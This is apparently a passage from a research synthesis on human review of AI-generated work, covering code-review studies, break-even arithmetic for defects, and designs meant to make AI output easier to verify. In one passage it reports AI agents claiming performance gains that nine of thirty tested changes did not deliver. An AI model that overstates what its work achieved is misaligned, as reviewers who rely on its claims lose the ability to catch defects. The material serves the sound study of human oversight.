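If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as each extra defect wastes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03) on average. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment is worth its price.

Lijo applies it to the consulting experiment mentioned earlier. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a business problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after getting an overview of how to write prompts.

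| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even defect cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 49 min |
| GPT-4 with prompting overview | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 47 min |

The group with the overview saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it would break even if each wrong answer wasted about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). The group with GPT-4 alone saved less time but made fewer additional mistakes, so its break-even point was nearly the same. For both groups, using AI on this problem saved time overall only if a wrong answer wasted less than about 48 minutes.

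That is slightly longer than it took to solve the problem by hand. If a manager knew which answers were wrong and had a colleague redo them in 38 minutes each, GPT-4 would still have saved a little time. But the manager would have to check the correct answers too. Redoing the additional wrong answers would use up all but about two minutes of the time saved per answer, and few people could judge a business case that quickly. If a wrong answer instead reached the client and wasted ten hours, the group with the overview would have lost about 135 minutes per consultant.

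The 48 minutes applies to a single problem, chosen so that the model would fail. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants in the same research took 25% less time and produced better work, so there was no loss of quality to weigh against the time saved. A firm's trade-off depends on how often its staff meet the harder kind of problem without recognizing it. Suppose that one task in ten is like this one, that the other nine take just as long by hand, and that AI shortens those nine by 25% without adding errors. The average saving is 9.7 minutes per task, with about 2.5 additional wrong answers per hundred tasks, and the break-even figure rises to roughly 395 minutes. Consultants who could recognize the tenth task and do it by hand would avoid the trade-off.

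AI can also make work slower and better. Lijo cites an experiment in which physicians using AI took 119 seconds longer per case, with a confidence interval of 17 to 221 seconds, and scored 6.5% higher on clinical reasoning. The timing covers the whole case, so it does not show how much of the extra time was spent reading the AI's answers. The experiment also reported a reasoning score rather than an error rate, so it cannot show when the extra time is worthwhile. If those two minutes prevented one serious error in every 50 cases, they would be worthwhile whenever such an error took more than about 100 minutes to fix, before counting any harm to the patient.

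## Do code reviewers approve AI-written changes without examining them?

A code-review system records who approved a change, when they did so and whether they commented, but not whether they read the code. It is therefore hard to tell how often reviewers rubber-stamp AI-written changes, or approve them without examining them. Two large studies seem to give opposite answers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company for 28 months and found that people reviewed and commented on a shrinking share of its changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared hundreds of companies and found that review took longer and involved more comments after a company adopted AI coding agents.

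### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged PRs within a year. The company set no limits on their use of AI coding tools. It gave He and colleagues its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 PRs. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 PRs a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of PRs carried the company's label for AI-written work.

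The number of pull requests (PRs) grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half of all PRs. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

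Because the volume of PRs tripled, the number in a group can rise even as its percentage falls. The table shows roughly how many PRs fell into each group in April 2026 for every 100 that the company handled in early 2025. The calculation assumes that the review shares and the growth in volume refer to the same months.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 (100 PRs) | April 2026 (310 PRs) |
|---|---|---|
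| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the PR | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two-thirds more PRs than before, but the number per reviewer hardly changed. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three PRs a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. It seems that reviewers had a fixed amount of time for detailed comments, and that the additional PRs were either approved without comment or got no human review.

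The number of PRs that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, faster than in either of the other groups. These PRs don't count as rubber-stamping, because no reviewer saw them. Late in the period, the company began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline came from company policy rather than the habits of individual reviewers.

Reviewers also examined AI-written changes at least as closely as other changes. He et al. compared PRs with and without the AI label by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, PRs with the label were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The decline in human review therefore affected human-written changes too. The comparison is less reliable for the last few months, when few PRs lacked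 the label. The company may also have applied the label more often to safer changes.

### Hundreds of companies where review slowed

Chen and Stratton used data from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, up to March 2026. They compared how each firm changed after adopting AI agents with how other firms changed over the same months. After adoption, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

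Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with 655 firms and data up to August 2026. The figures in the table come from a summary of that version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* by the software writer Chris Woodruff (2026).

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
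| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labor spent on coding (estimate) | −22.7% |
| Labor spent on review (estimate) | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Woodruff had published an essay that same week claiming that most teams respond to a large increase in AI-written code by approving it without examining it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff now thinks reviewers are catching the additional defects, because bug reports have not risen even though reviewers are receiving more code and its quality is worse.

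That is plausible, but bug reports could have stayed level for other reasons. Chen and Stratton point out that firms may never deploy some of the additional code, and code that nobody runs produces no bug reports. Users also take time to find bugs, and many never report them. Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on outages, which would be a better measure of serious defects.

### What an approval or a comment can show

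Silent approvals were common before AI wrote much code. At He and colleagues' company, about half of PRs were silently approved even when few carried the AI label. Careful reviewers often have nothing to say about a change. A reviewer who found every defect and commented only on defects would silently approve 90% of changes if 10% were defective, and 95% if the AI improved and the defect rate fell to 5%.

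AI reviewers can also reduce the number of human comments without making people less careful. If an AI reviewer points out a missing test within seconds and the author adds it, a colleague who reads the change an hour later has one less thing to mention. AI review spread through the company during the same months that human comments became less common, so this may account for some of the decline, though He and colleagues' data cannot show how much.

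People also reject changes without saying why. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 PRs in which AI agents tried to make public software run faster, and found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections. Some of the people who rejected these PRs had probably read them but did not write anything down.

A written comment is better evidence that someone looked at a change, but it may not be about the code's quality. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, used text-matching rules to sort human comments on public PRs. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written PRs, 26% of the human comments on agent-written PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written PRs. The remaining comments included serious criticism, but also "thanks" and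 "lgtm" (looks good to me).

Instructions to agents could account for most of the 38.6% rise in comments that Chen and Stratton found. If they made up 1.6% of comments before firms adopted agents and 26% afterwards, leaving them out would shrink the rise to about 4%. The true correction is probably smaller, because agents did not write every change at these firms and commercial teams may comment differently from public projects. Reviewers can also read a change carefully before instructing an agent, just as they can before making a request to a human colleague.

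Comments per line of code are harder still to interpret. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that human review comments per line have fallen in leading open-source AI projects as output has grown, and that the rate is far lower for automated accounts. They take this as evidence that review is under strain, and propose requiring AI developers to explain their work to auditors. But the rate can also fall because changes get longer. At He and colleagues' company, the median PR grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who wrote two comments on each would leave 43% fewer comments per line without changing any habits. However, 61 lines take more checking than 35, so the same two comments may reflect a less thorough review.

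Review times have a similar problem, because they include nights, weekends and time spent waiting for replies. He and colleagues measure the time from the first human review to merging. A reviewer who asks a question on Friday afternoon and approves the answer on Monday morning adds more than two days to the measured time, but may have spent only ten minutes reading.

### What a revert or a merge can show

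If reviewers were letting more defects through, developers might have to revert more changes. At He and colleagues' company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all PRs. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since developers would probably be quick to revert a change that broke the product within hours.

Most problems that take time to appear don't lead to a revert. In the earlier sales-tax example, customers abroad might not complain about their invoices for weeks, and by then other changes may depend on the faulty code, so the team would probably write a fix instead of reverting the original change. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and teams seldom revert code that is merely hard to maintain.

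He and colleagues counted how many of a developer's PRs reverted earlier work, not how often others had to revert that developer's work, so their figures cannot show whether silently approved changes caused more problems than changes with a written review. Although the share of PRs that were reverts fell, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold because developers were submitting so many more PRs.

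The figures for bug fixes are less reassuring. Bug-fix PRs per developer rose about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or the new code may have contained more bugs. To distinguish these explanations, He and colleagues looked at the one or two weeks after developers merged an AI-written PR. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. He and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

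Qi and colleagues tested 30 merged changes that AI agents had written to speed up software by running them. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three fell short of it, and nine gave no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs its tests did not cover.

One of the PRs they describe shows how reviewers can comment on a change without fully checking it. An AI agent claimed to have cut a scheduling calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes after the agent opened the PR, one maintainer (someone who looks after the project's code) suggested a stricter limit for its speed test. Another maintainer approved the change with a comment, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the PR was opened. Both had read enough to respond, but neither reported rerunning the speed test.

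Maintainers may also judge a change partly by who wrote it. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in a project. Including tests or measurements made no detectable difference. This could mean maintainers barely looked at the contents, but they may have noticed qualities the researchers did not measure. According to the checking formula, maintainers should rely on a track record if it is a good guide to the next change.

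### What public repositories show

Many software projects keep their code and reviews on public websites such as GitHub, where researchers can study thousands of projects at once. Estimates of the share of AI-written changes that go unreviewed range from under 2% to more than 80%, largely because researchers count different things.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul et al., 2026) measured the share of merged pull requests (PRs) that had no comment or review from any person other than the author. The share was 79% for PRs that people wrote with an AI agent and submitted from their own accounts, 19.8% for PRs written without an agent, and 1.7% for PRs that an agent submitted from its own account.

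Part of this gap probably comes from who is listed as the author. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it. If the PR is in the agent's name, the developer counts as a reviewer, but if it is in the developer's name, the PR is recorded as unreviewed even though the developer did the same reading.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agent-written PRs get independent review more often than human-written ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not. In their sample, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written PRs. The comparable figure for human-written PRs was 21.5%.

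Duma and colleagues counted both merged and unmerged PRs. Of 33,596 agent-written PRs, 61% received no review and about 23% were reviewed only by AI, so only about 16% had any human review. But agents are often used in projects where people review few PRs, whoever wrote them. In projects that had both agent-written and human-written PRs, people reviewed 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones.

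| Study | PRs counted | AI-written PRs without human review | Human-written PRs without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, submitted by a person | Merged | 79% | 19.8% |
| Gao and colleagues, submitted by an agent | Merged | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| Duma and colleagues, projects with both kinds | All | 70% | 69% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged | Over 50% | About 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, early 2026 | Merged | About 14% | About 14% |

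The estimates for human-written PRs in the last column run from 14% to 69%, even though these studies all draw on popular or well-documented public projects, so quoting a single figure is risky. Which PRs and which kinds of comment the researchers counted can evidently affect the estimate more than whether AI wrote the code.

The share of PRs that get no feedback also varies with who submits them. In Gao and colleagues' data, 87% of merged AI-assisted PRs from people with no existing code in the project had no outside feedback, compared with 61% for those who had contributed the most code. Among human-written PRs, 23% of newcomers' and 15% of leading contributors' got no feedback, although newcomers' PRs drew more comments on average. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy tasks, which need less discussion, but they did not test this.

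In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about the same level as for human-written PRs by early 2026. They read this as developers giving up an early habit of merging agents' work unchecked. The share could also have fallen because projects that were already more careful began using agents, without any developer changing their behavior.

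Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with work by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. Both findings can be true, because more PRs may get some human attention while each gets less of it.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) offers the best evidence on whether agents make reviews lighter. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after they began working with AI agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, and Awan therefore attributes the change to a wider trend. Developers working with agents wrote 77% longer PR descriptions and improved slightly on three measures of testing.

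Developers in the comparison group may also have used AI, since people can use a chatbot or an AI code editor without leaving a trace in the repository. If so, AI could still be causing the wider trend. Awan's results only make it unlikely that the arrival of agents in a particular project makes its reviewers less thorough.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when the studies are compared on the same measures. He and colleagues also found that AI-labeled PRs took longer to review and drew more comments than other PRs. After the mandate, the average number of review comments per PR rose clearly at their company, but the share of PRs with a written reviewer comment fell, so comments had probably become concentrated on fewer PRs. Someone who saw only the average might have concluded that review was becoming more thorough, as Woodruff did from Chen and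 Stratton's figures.

At the company, the slowest tenth of PRs that got a written human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish before volume surged, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Across all PRs, the equivalent figure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because a smaller share were getting detailed human review.

When some changes skip human review, the remaining reviews can look slower. Suppose a team has 60 small changes that take two hours each to approve and 40 large ones that take 20 hours each, for an average of 9.2 hours. If an AI reviewer takes over half of the small changes, the average for human reviewers rises to 12.3 hours, although each review takes as long as before. This may have contributed to the slowdown that Chen and Stratton found, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since Woodruff reports that people still do most of the reviewing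 at their firms.

The studies also make different comparisons. He and colleagues' figures on human review show how one company changed over time. Chen and Stratton measure how firms that adopted agents changed relative to firms that had not, which removes any trend the two groups share. If comments per change fell by 40% at other firms but stayed level at firms with agents, their method would show a large increase. Awan found a shared trend toward lighter review in public projects, but it is unknown whether commercial firms have followed it.

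The difference in study periods explains little. Chen and Stratton's August version ends in March 2026, only a month before He and colleagues' data, and already shows slower reviews and more comments. A company's stage of adoption might matter more. At He and colleagues' company, delays grew through 2025, then shrank as PRs began to bypass human reviewers. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, recalls that engineering directors began calling review the bottleneck in January 2026. Many firms in Chen and Stratton's sample may therefore have reached the stage where reviews slow down only recently, and some may later bypass human review too. If this conjecture is right, approval times will eventually fall at the earliest adopters, while fewer of their changes get a human review.

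The type of firm is another possible reason. Jellyfish's customers pay to monitor their engineering work, and *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier article by Chen and Stratton, described its data as coming from client firms that had opted into research. Woodruff suspects that such firms are more disciplined than most. The company that He and colleagues studied was unusual because it had publicly committed to doubling its merged PRs. An engineer there who spent an hour reviewing a colleague's change had an hour less for work that counted toward their own total. The company might also be an outlier, since an average over 655 firms can rise while review gets thinner at some of them. With data from only one company that had such a target, nobody can say how much the target mattered.

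The figures do not show that the two samples differ in their use of automated review, the most obvious possible difference between them. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of Chen and Stratton's firms had adopted AI review tools and that people still did most of the reviewing. People also did most of the reviewing at He and colleagues' company, where bots accounted for about 38% of recorded reviews over the whole period. AI review is also becoming more common generally. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub figures showing that an AI agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform.

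Whether an AI reviewer can approve changes may matter more than whether a firm has one. An AI reviewer that only adds comments gives people more to read, while one that can approve changes reduces their work. The company that He and colleagues studied moved toward automatic approval. Woodruff reports that one engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described a firm that instead began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code, after AI-written changes caused outages.

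## Does making output easier to check improve review?

Automatic approval and a senior engineer's sign-off both affect who approves an AI-written change, but neither makes it easier to tell whether the change is right. Other remedies try to reduce the effort of checking. The checking formula predicts that fewer defects escape when reviewers search faster. It assumes that the search gets faster for every defect, but most designs speed up only part of the check.

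| Design | Work it removes | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | Finding the lines that changed | Finding unchanged code that the change affects |
| Small, ordered parts | Working out which lines serve which purpose | Checking that the parts work together |
| Source links | Searching for the source | Reading it, judging it and noticing what is missing |
| Attached tests and results | Writing and running those tests | Thinking of cases the tests leave out |
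| Marks on uncertain passages | Deciding where to look first | Checking those passages, and deciding how far to trust the rest |
| Smaller questions | Judging everything at once | Making sure the questions cover the original one |

A design can backfire if the reviewer mistakes the part it made easy for the whole check.

### An error outside the diff

Suppose an online shop's program has a function that looks up a customer's discount. For a 15% discount, it returns the number 15. An AI agent changes the function to return 0.15 and updates the checkout page, which uses that number to calculate the price. The diff marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign:

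```
- return 15
+ return 0.15

- price * (1 - discount / 100)
+ price * (1 - discount)
```

A reviewer can check these two new lines in a minute. Both are correct, and a $100 item still sells for $85. But the refund page also uses the discount, and the agent did not change that page, so it does not appear in the diff. The page still divides the discount by 100, so it now refunds $99.85 to a customer who paid $85.

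The tests may miss this too. Programmers often keep a test simple by typing in a fixed value, so the refund test might use a discount of 15 instead of getting one from the function. The test would then pass both before and after the change.

A diff can look clean even when the change causes a defect elsewhere in the program. Suppose 10% of changes cause a defect, and half of those defects are in unchanged code. A reviewer who reads every diff perfectly catches the other half. Out of every 100 changes, 95 look clean, but five of those 95 (5.3%) still cause a defect. Using the figures from the ten-hour example, if a defect in the rest of the program takes five minutes on average to find, the reviewer should spend another nine minutes searching there. A reviewer who thinks the diff shows everything relevant will approve the change immediately.

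Showing reviewers more of what the change affects would work better than removing the diff, since few of them would read the whole program instead. Change impact analysis does this by tracing which other parts of a program depend on the changed lines, so in this example it could list the refund page. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which reviewers using such a tool worked quickly and found more bugs. Only 11 people took part, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The tool could also easily miss a separate program, perhaps at another company, that reads the same discount.

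### Smaller changes and the order of reading

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which review was significantly more effective for small changes than for longer, more complex ones. This does not show that splitting a large change helps, because the reviewer still has the same number of lines to read.

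Di Biase and colleagues tested whether splitting up changes improves review. They had 28 developers and students review two changes to a small video game, a reorganization of existing code and a new feature. Half got both changes in one pull request, and the other half got a separate pull request for each. Those with separate pull requests raised fewer false alarms and looked more at the surrounding code, but they did not find more defects or better understand the reasons for the changes.

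With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. An earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, with 18 students, was more encouraging. Participants did better on split changes and took about the same time. Fewer false alarms are useful in any case, because someone has to investigate each one.

Splitting a PR can also separate code that a reviewer needs to see together. If the agent had submitted the new discount function and the new checkout calculation as two PRs, each diff would have been shorter, but neither would have shown both lines that have to agree.

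There is less evidence on the best order for reading a change. In an eye-tracking experiment by Uwano and colleagues, reviewers who spent too little time first reading through the whole code took longer to find defects, and a later replication found the same. This suggests giving reviewers an overview before the details. But the participants chose how long to spend on the first reading, and better programmers may simply spend longer on it. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) notes that the order in which people read large changes remains unexplained, and that many experiments use small changes to unfamiliar programs, without the context reviewers have at work.

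Even a small change can be hard to judge when the surrounding code is complex. Platforms such as GitHub let a reviewer propose a revision to a few lines, which others can accept or reject with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants judged such revisions. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex, while labelling the revision as human or AI made no detectable difference. The one-click format saves people from turning a comment into code and makes accepting easy, but it doesn't help them understand the surrounding code.

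### What passing tests leave to the reviewer

Reviewers seem to know that tests are not enough, at least when asked. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about what evidence they would need to approve a change. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said their own reasoning through critical cases would be sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

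*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automatic tests. They were less willing when AI had written the change, for all eight types of change in the survey. The gap was largest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does: 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version, and only 21 were more willing. Because a refactor should leave the program's behavior unchanged, passing tests should be especially reassuring, but only if the tests cover everything the program does.

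The survey probably overstates the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. Both surveys also record what people say they would do, and a reviewer with twenty pull requests waiting may do less than that.

A reviewer's confidence is also a poor sign that the check was thorough. O'Brien and colleagues collected accounts from researchers who program, and found no reliable connection between these researchers' confidence in their evaluation of the AI's code and the checks they reported. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI tool and their own ability to do the task.

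### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Tests and source links let a reviewer check an answer without knowing how the AI reached it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are likely to improve decisions only if they help people check the answer. The goal is complementary performance, where a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, and this requires the person to recognize when the AI is wrong. A faithful account of the AI's reasoning often doesn't help the person do that, since an AI can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons or a right answer for bad ones. An explanation helps if it makes confirming the answer much easier than finding it, as a highlighted route through a maze does.

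The same format can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted reference work that says so. The reader can check the claim from that sentence alone. Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. Anyone who reads only the highlighted part will agree with the AI, just as anyone who reads only the discount diff will approve it.

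How much evidence a reader needs also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine trying to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. A highlighted route to one exit shows that people can reach it, but not that the other two are farther away. For that, the AI would have to show the shortest route to each exit. Similarly, if the analysts' brief recommends buying one of three companies, links to that company's figures cannot show that it is better than the other two.

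Fok and Weld compare their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five results where the explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI showed complementary performance, meaning they beat both the AI alone and unaided humans. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow verification, and only three showed complementary performance. In those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

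The fit is very good, partly because the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. For example, they put two studies of questions about long texts in opposite groups because one study used written reasons and the other used interactive explanations. That is defensible, since people can question an interactive explanation, but someone who had not seen the results might have sorted the studies differently.

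Being able to verify an answer is also not always enough. In the two Wikipedia studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues stopped early, the highlighted sentences let readers verify answers but saved them little work. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's theory that an explanation must make verification easy enough.

Even perfect verification can add little if the AI is usually wrong. In one of their examples, a person who labels 80% of images correctly works with an AI that labels 10% correctly, and the person can always tell when the AI is right. The person's accuracy rises only to 82%, because they still have to label the other 90% of the images themselves.

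### When the AI chooses the evidence

One objection to relying on AI-supplied evidence is that the AI chose it. A well-selected quotation may convince a reader without showing whether the claim is true. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a person check the answer.

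Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of evidence have this effect. They had online workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict, and different groups of workers saw different parts of this material. The main results cover 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict and was right only about 60% of the time.

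When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate than people without help (79.3% compared with 71.3%). When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level where the verdict was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. These results partly support both sides of the argument, because quotations gave people something to check, but the reasoning and verdict together persuaded people even when the verdict was wrong. Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because people ignored them.

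The benefit of quotations did not last. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced it. Experienced reviewers may already know how to find the evidence. Source links could still save them time, which these accuracy figures don't measure.

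Jain and colleagues' software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, but not that the page was reliable or that the quotation left out nothing important. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sourced answer can go wrong: the answer may misstate the evidence, the system may have retrieved the wrong evidence, or the underlying data may be wrong or incomplete. A link makes the first kind of error much easier to catch than the other two.

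In an example from Lee and colleagues, a user asks a food-science chatbot why spinach is good for gout. The chatbot displays a table of the terms it looked up in its database, and the table includes gout but not spinach. Everything in the table is correct, so the user can detect the problem only by noticing that the row for spinach is missing. Lee and colleagues also watched six people with food-science experience use a more elaborate display, and concluded that people cannot check for a fact that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

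### Marks of confidence and uncertainty

A label stating the AI's confidence in its answer takes almost no time to read, but it gives the reader no evidence to check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half the answers contained an important error, such as a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Some screenshots included a confidence rating, source icons or both.

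People rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones, giving them an average of 3.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.78. Among people who saw a confidence rating, the average accuracy score was 3.77 when the confidence rating was high and 3.62 when it was low. Warren and colleagues had assigned the confidence ratings without regard to whether the answers were right, yet the ratings affected people's judgments about as much as actual correctness did.

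Source icons did not clearly change the accuracy ratings compared with no indicator. Participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources, so the result shows how people react to the appearance of sourcing and is not a fair test of source links.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one way these marks could reduce checking. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer, so they didn't need to. The same person said they would probably skip the sources when in a rush. Several interviewees preferred displays that quoted the relevant passage, which saves opening a page and searching through it.

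Marking particular passages is more useful in principle, because it shows the reviewer where to start, but the benefit depends on how the passages are chosen. Language models assign each word or symbol a probability as they write, and some tools highlight the improbable ones. O'Brien and colleagues mention a study in which this did not change programmers' behavior. Warren and colleagues cite research in which highlighting the code that programmers were most likely to need to edit helped them finish faster. Highlighting improbable words or symbols may send reviewers to the wrong lines, because an unusual variable name can be correct and a common formula can be wrong for the task.

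Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers.

### Dividing a judgment into smaller questions

A design can break the original question into parts instead of showing evidence for an answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared this approach with showing people the AI's suggestions. They used 122 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, with tasks ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI behavior. Some participants worked unaided, and others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

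In the third version, the model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and sent those where its confidence was below 80% to a person for help. It then combined all the answers into a final one. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| | AI's own answer was right (46 questions) | AI's own answer was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
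| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing two candidate answers clearly helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the gain was small enough to be chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, and report that 61% of participants adopted an AI suggestion even when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues measure overreliance as a loss of accuracy compared with unaided work. By that measure there was none, because these participants did no worse than people working without AI. The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain.

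The candidate answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. That fits Fok and Weld's theory. On tedious questions, some people instead used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

Subtasks avoided the asymmetry only because they brought no clear improvement in either case. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less because they did not see its answers, but the interface did show the AI's proposed answer to each subtask. The AI also wrote the final answer, so the figures do not measure human judgment alone.

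On 16 reading comprehension questions, the majority answer was correct 37.5% of the time when people worked unaided and 62.5% of the time when they had subtasks. But the model requested human help with only 0.5% of those subtasks, and it also scored 62.5% on its own. Factual questions that required a web search are better evidence that people contributed. On those, the model requested help with almost half of the subtasks, and accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone. But there were only 20 questions, so the gain over unaided people was two more correct answers.

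On the questions about deception, every final answer in the subtask version was wrong because the model had divided up the wrong question. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The same could happen with the analysts' brief if someone divided the recommendation into questions about each company's revenue, debt and cash. Every answer could be correct without anyone having checked whether the shares were already too expensive.

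## Does making approval slower or harder improve review?

Reviewers can approve output without looking at it, even when it is easy to check. Some firms therefore add friction, a deliberate extra step before approval. The step may simply impose a delay, like an approve button that stays grey for a minute. Or it may require the reviewer to produce something: their own answer before they see the AI's, a written reason, a completed test or an explanation of the change.

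### A one-minute delay

The earlier reviewer bears only 30 of the 600 minutes that a missed defect wastes. One draft in ten is defective, and a defect takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to fix. Approving a draft unchecked loses this reviewer three minutes on average. A one-minute check would find 18% of defects but raise the average loss to 3.6 minutes, including the minute spent checking, so the reviewer doesn't check.

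Now suppose the firm adds a one-minute delay to every approval.

| Reviewer's average loss per draft | Approve unchecked | Check for one minute, then approve |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3.0 min | 3.6 min |
| Delay that starts after any check | 4.0 min | 4.6 min |
| Delay that the reviewer can use for checking | 4.0 min | 3.6 min |

In the second row, the delay adds a minute to both options, so the reviewer still approves without checking. Over 1,000 drafts, the delay takes almost 17 hours, 15 of them on the 900 drafts that were right, and the 100 defective drafts still go out.

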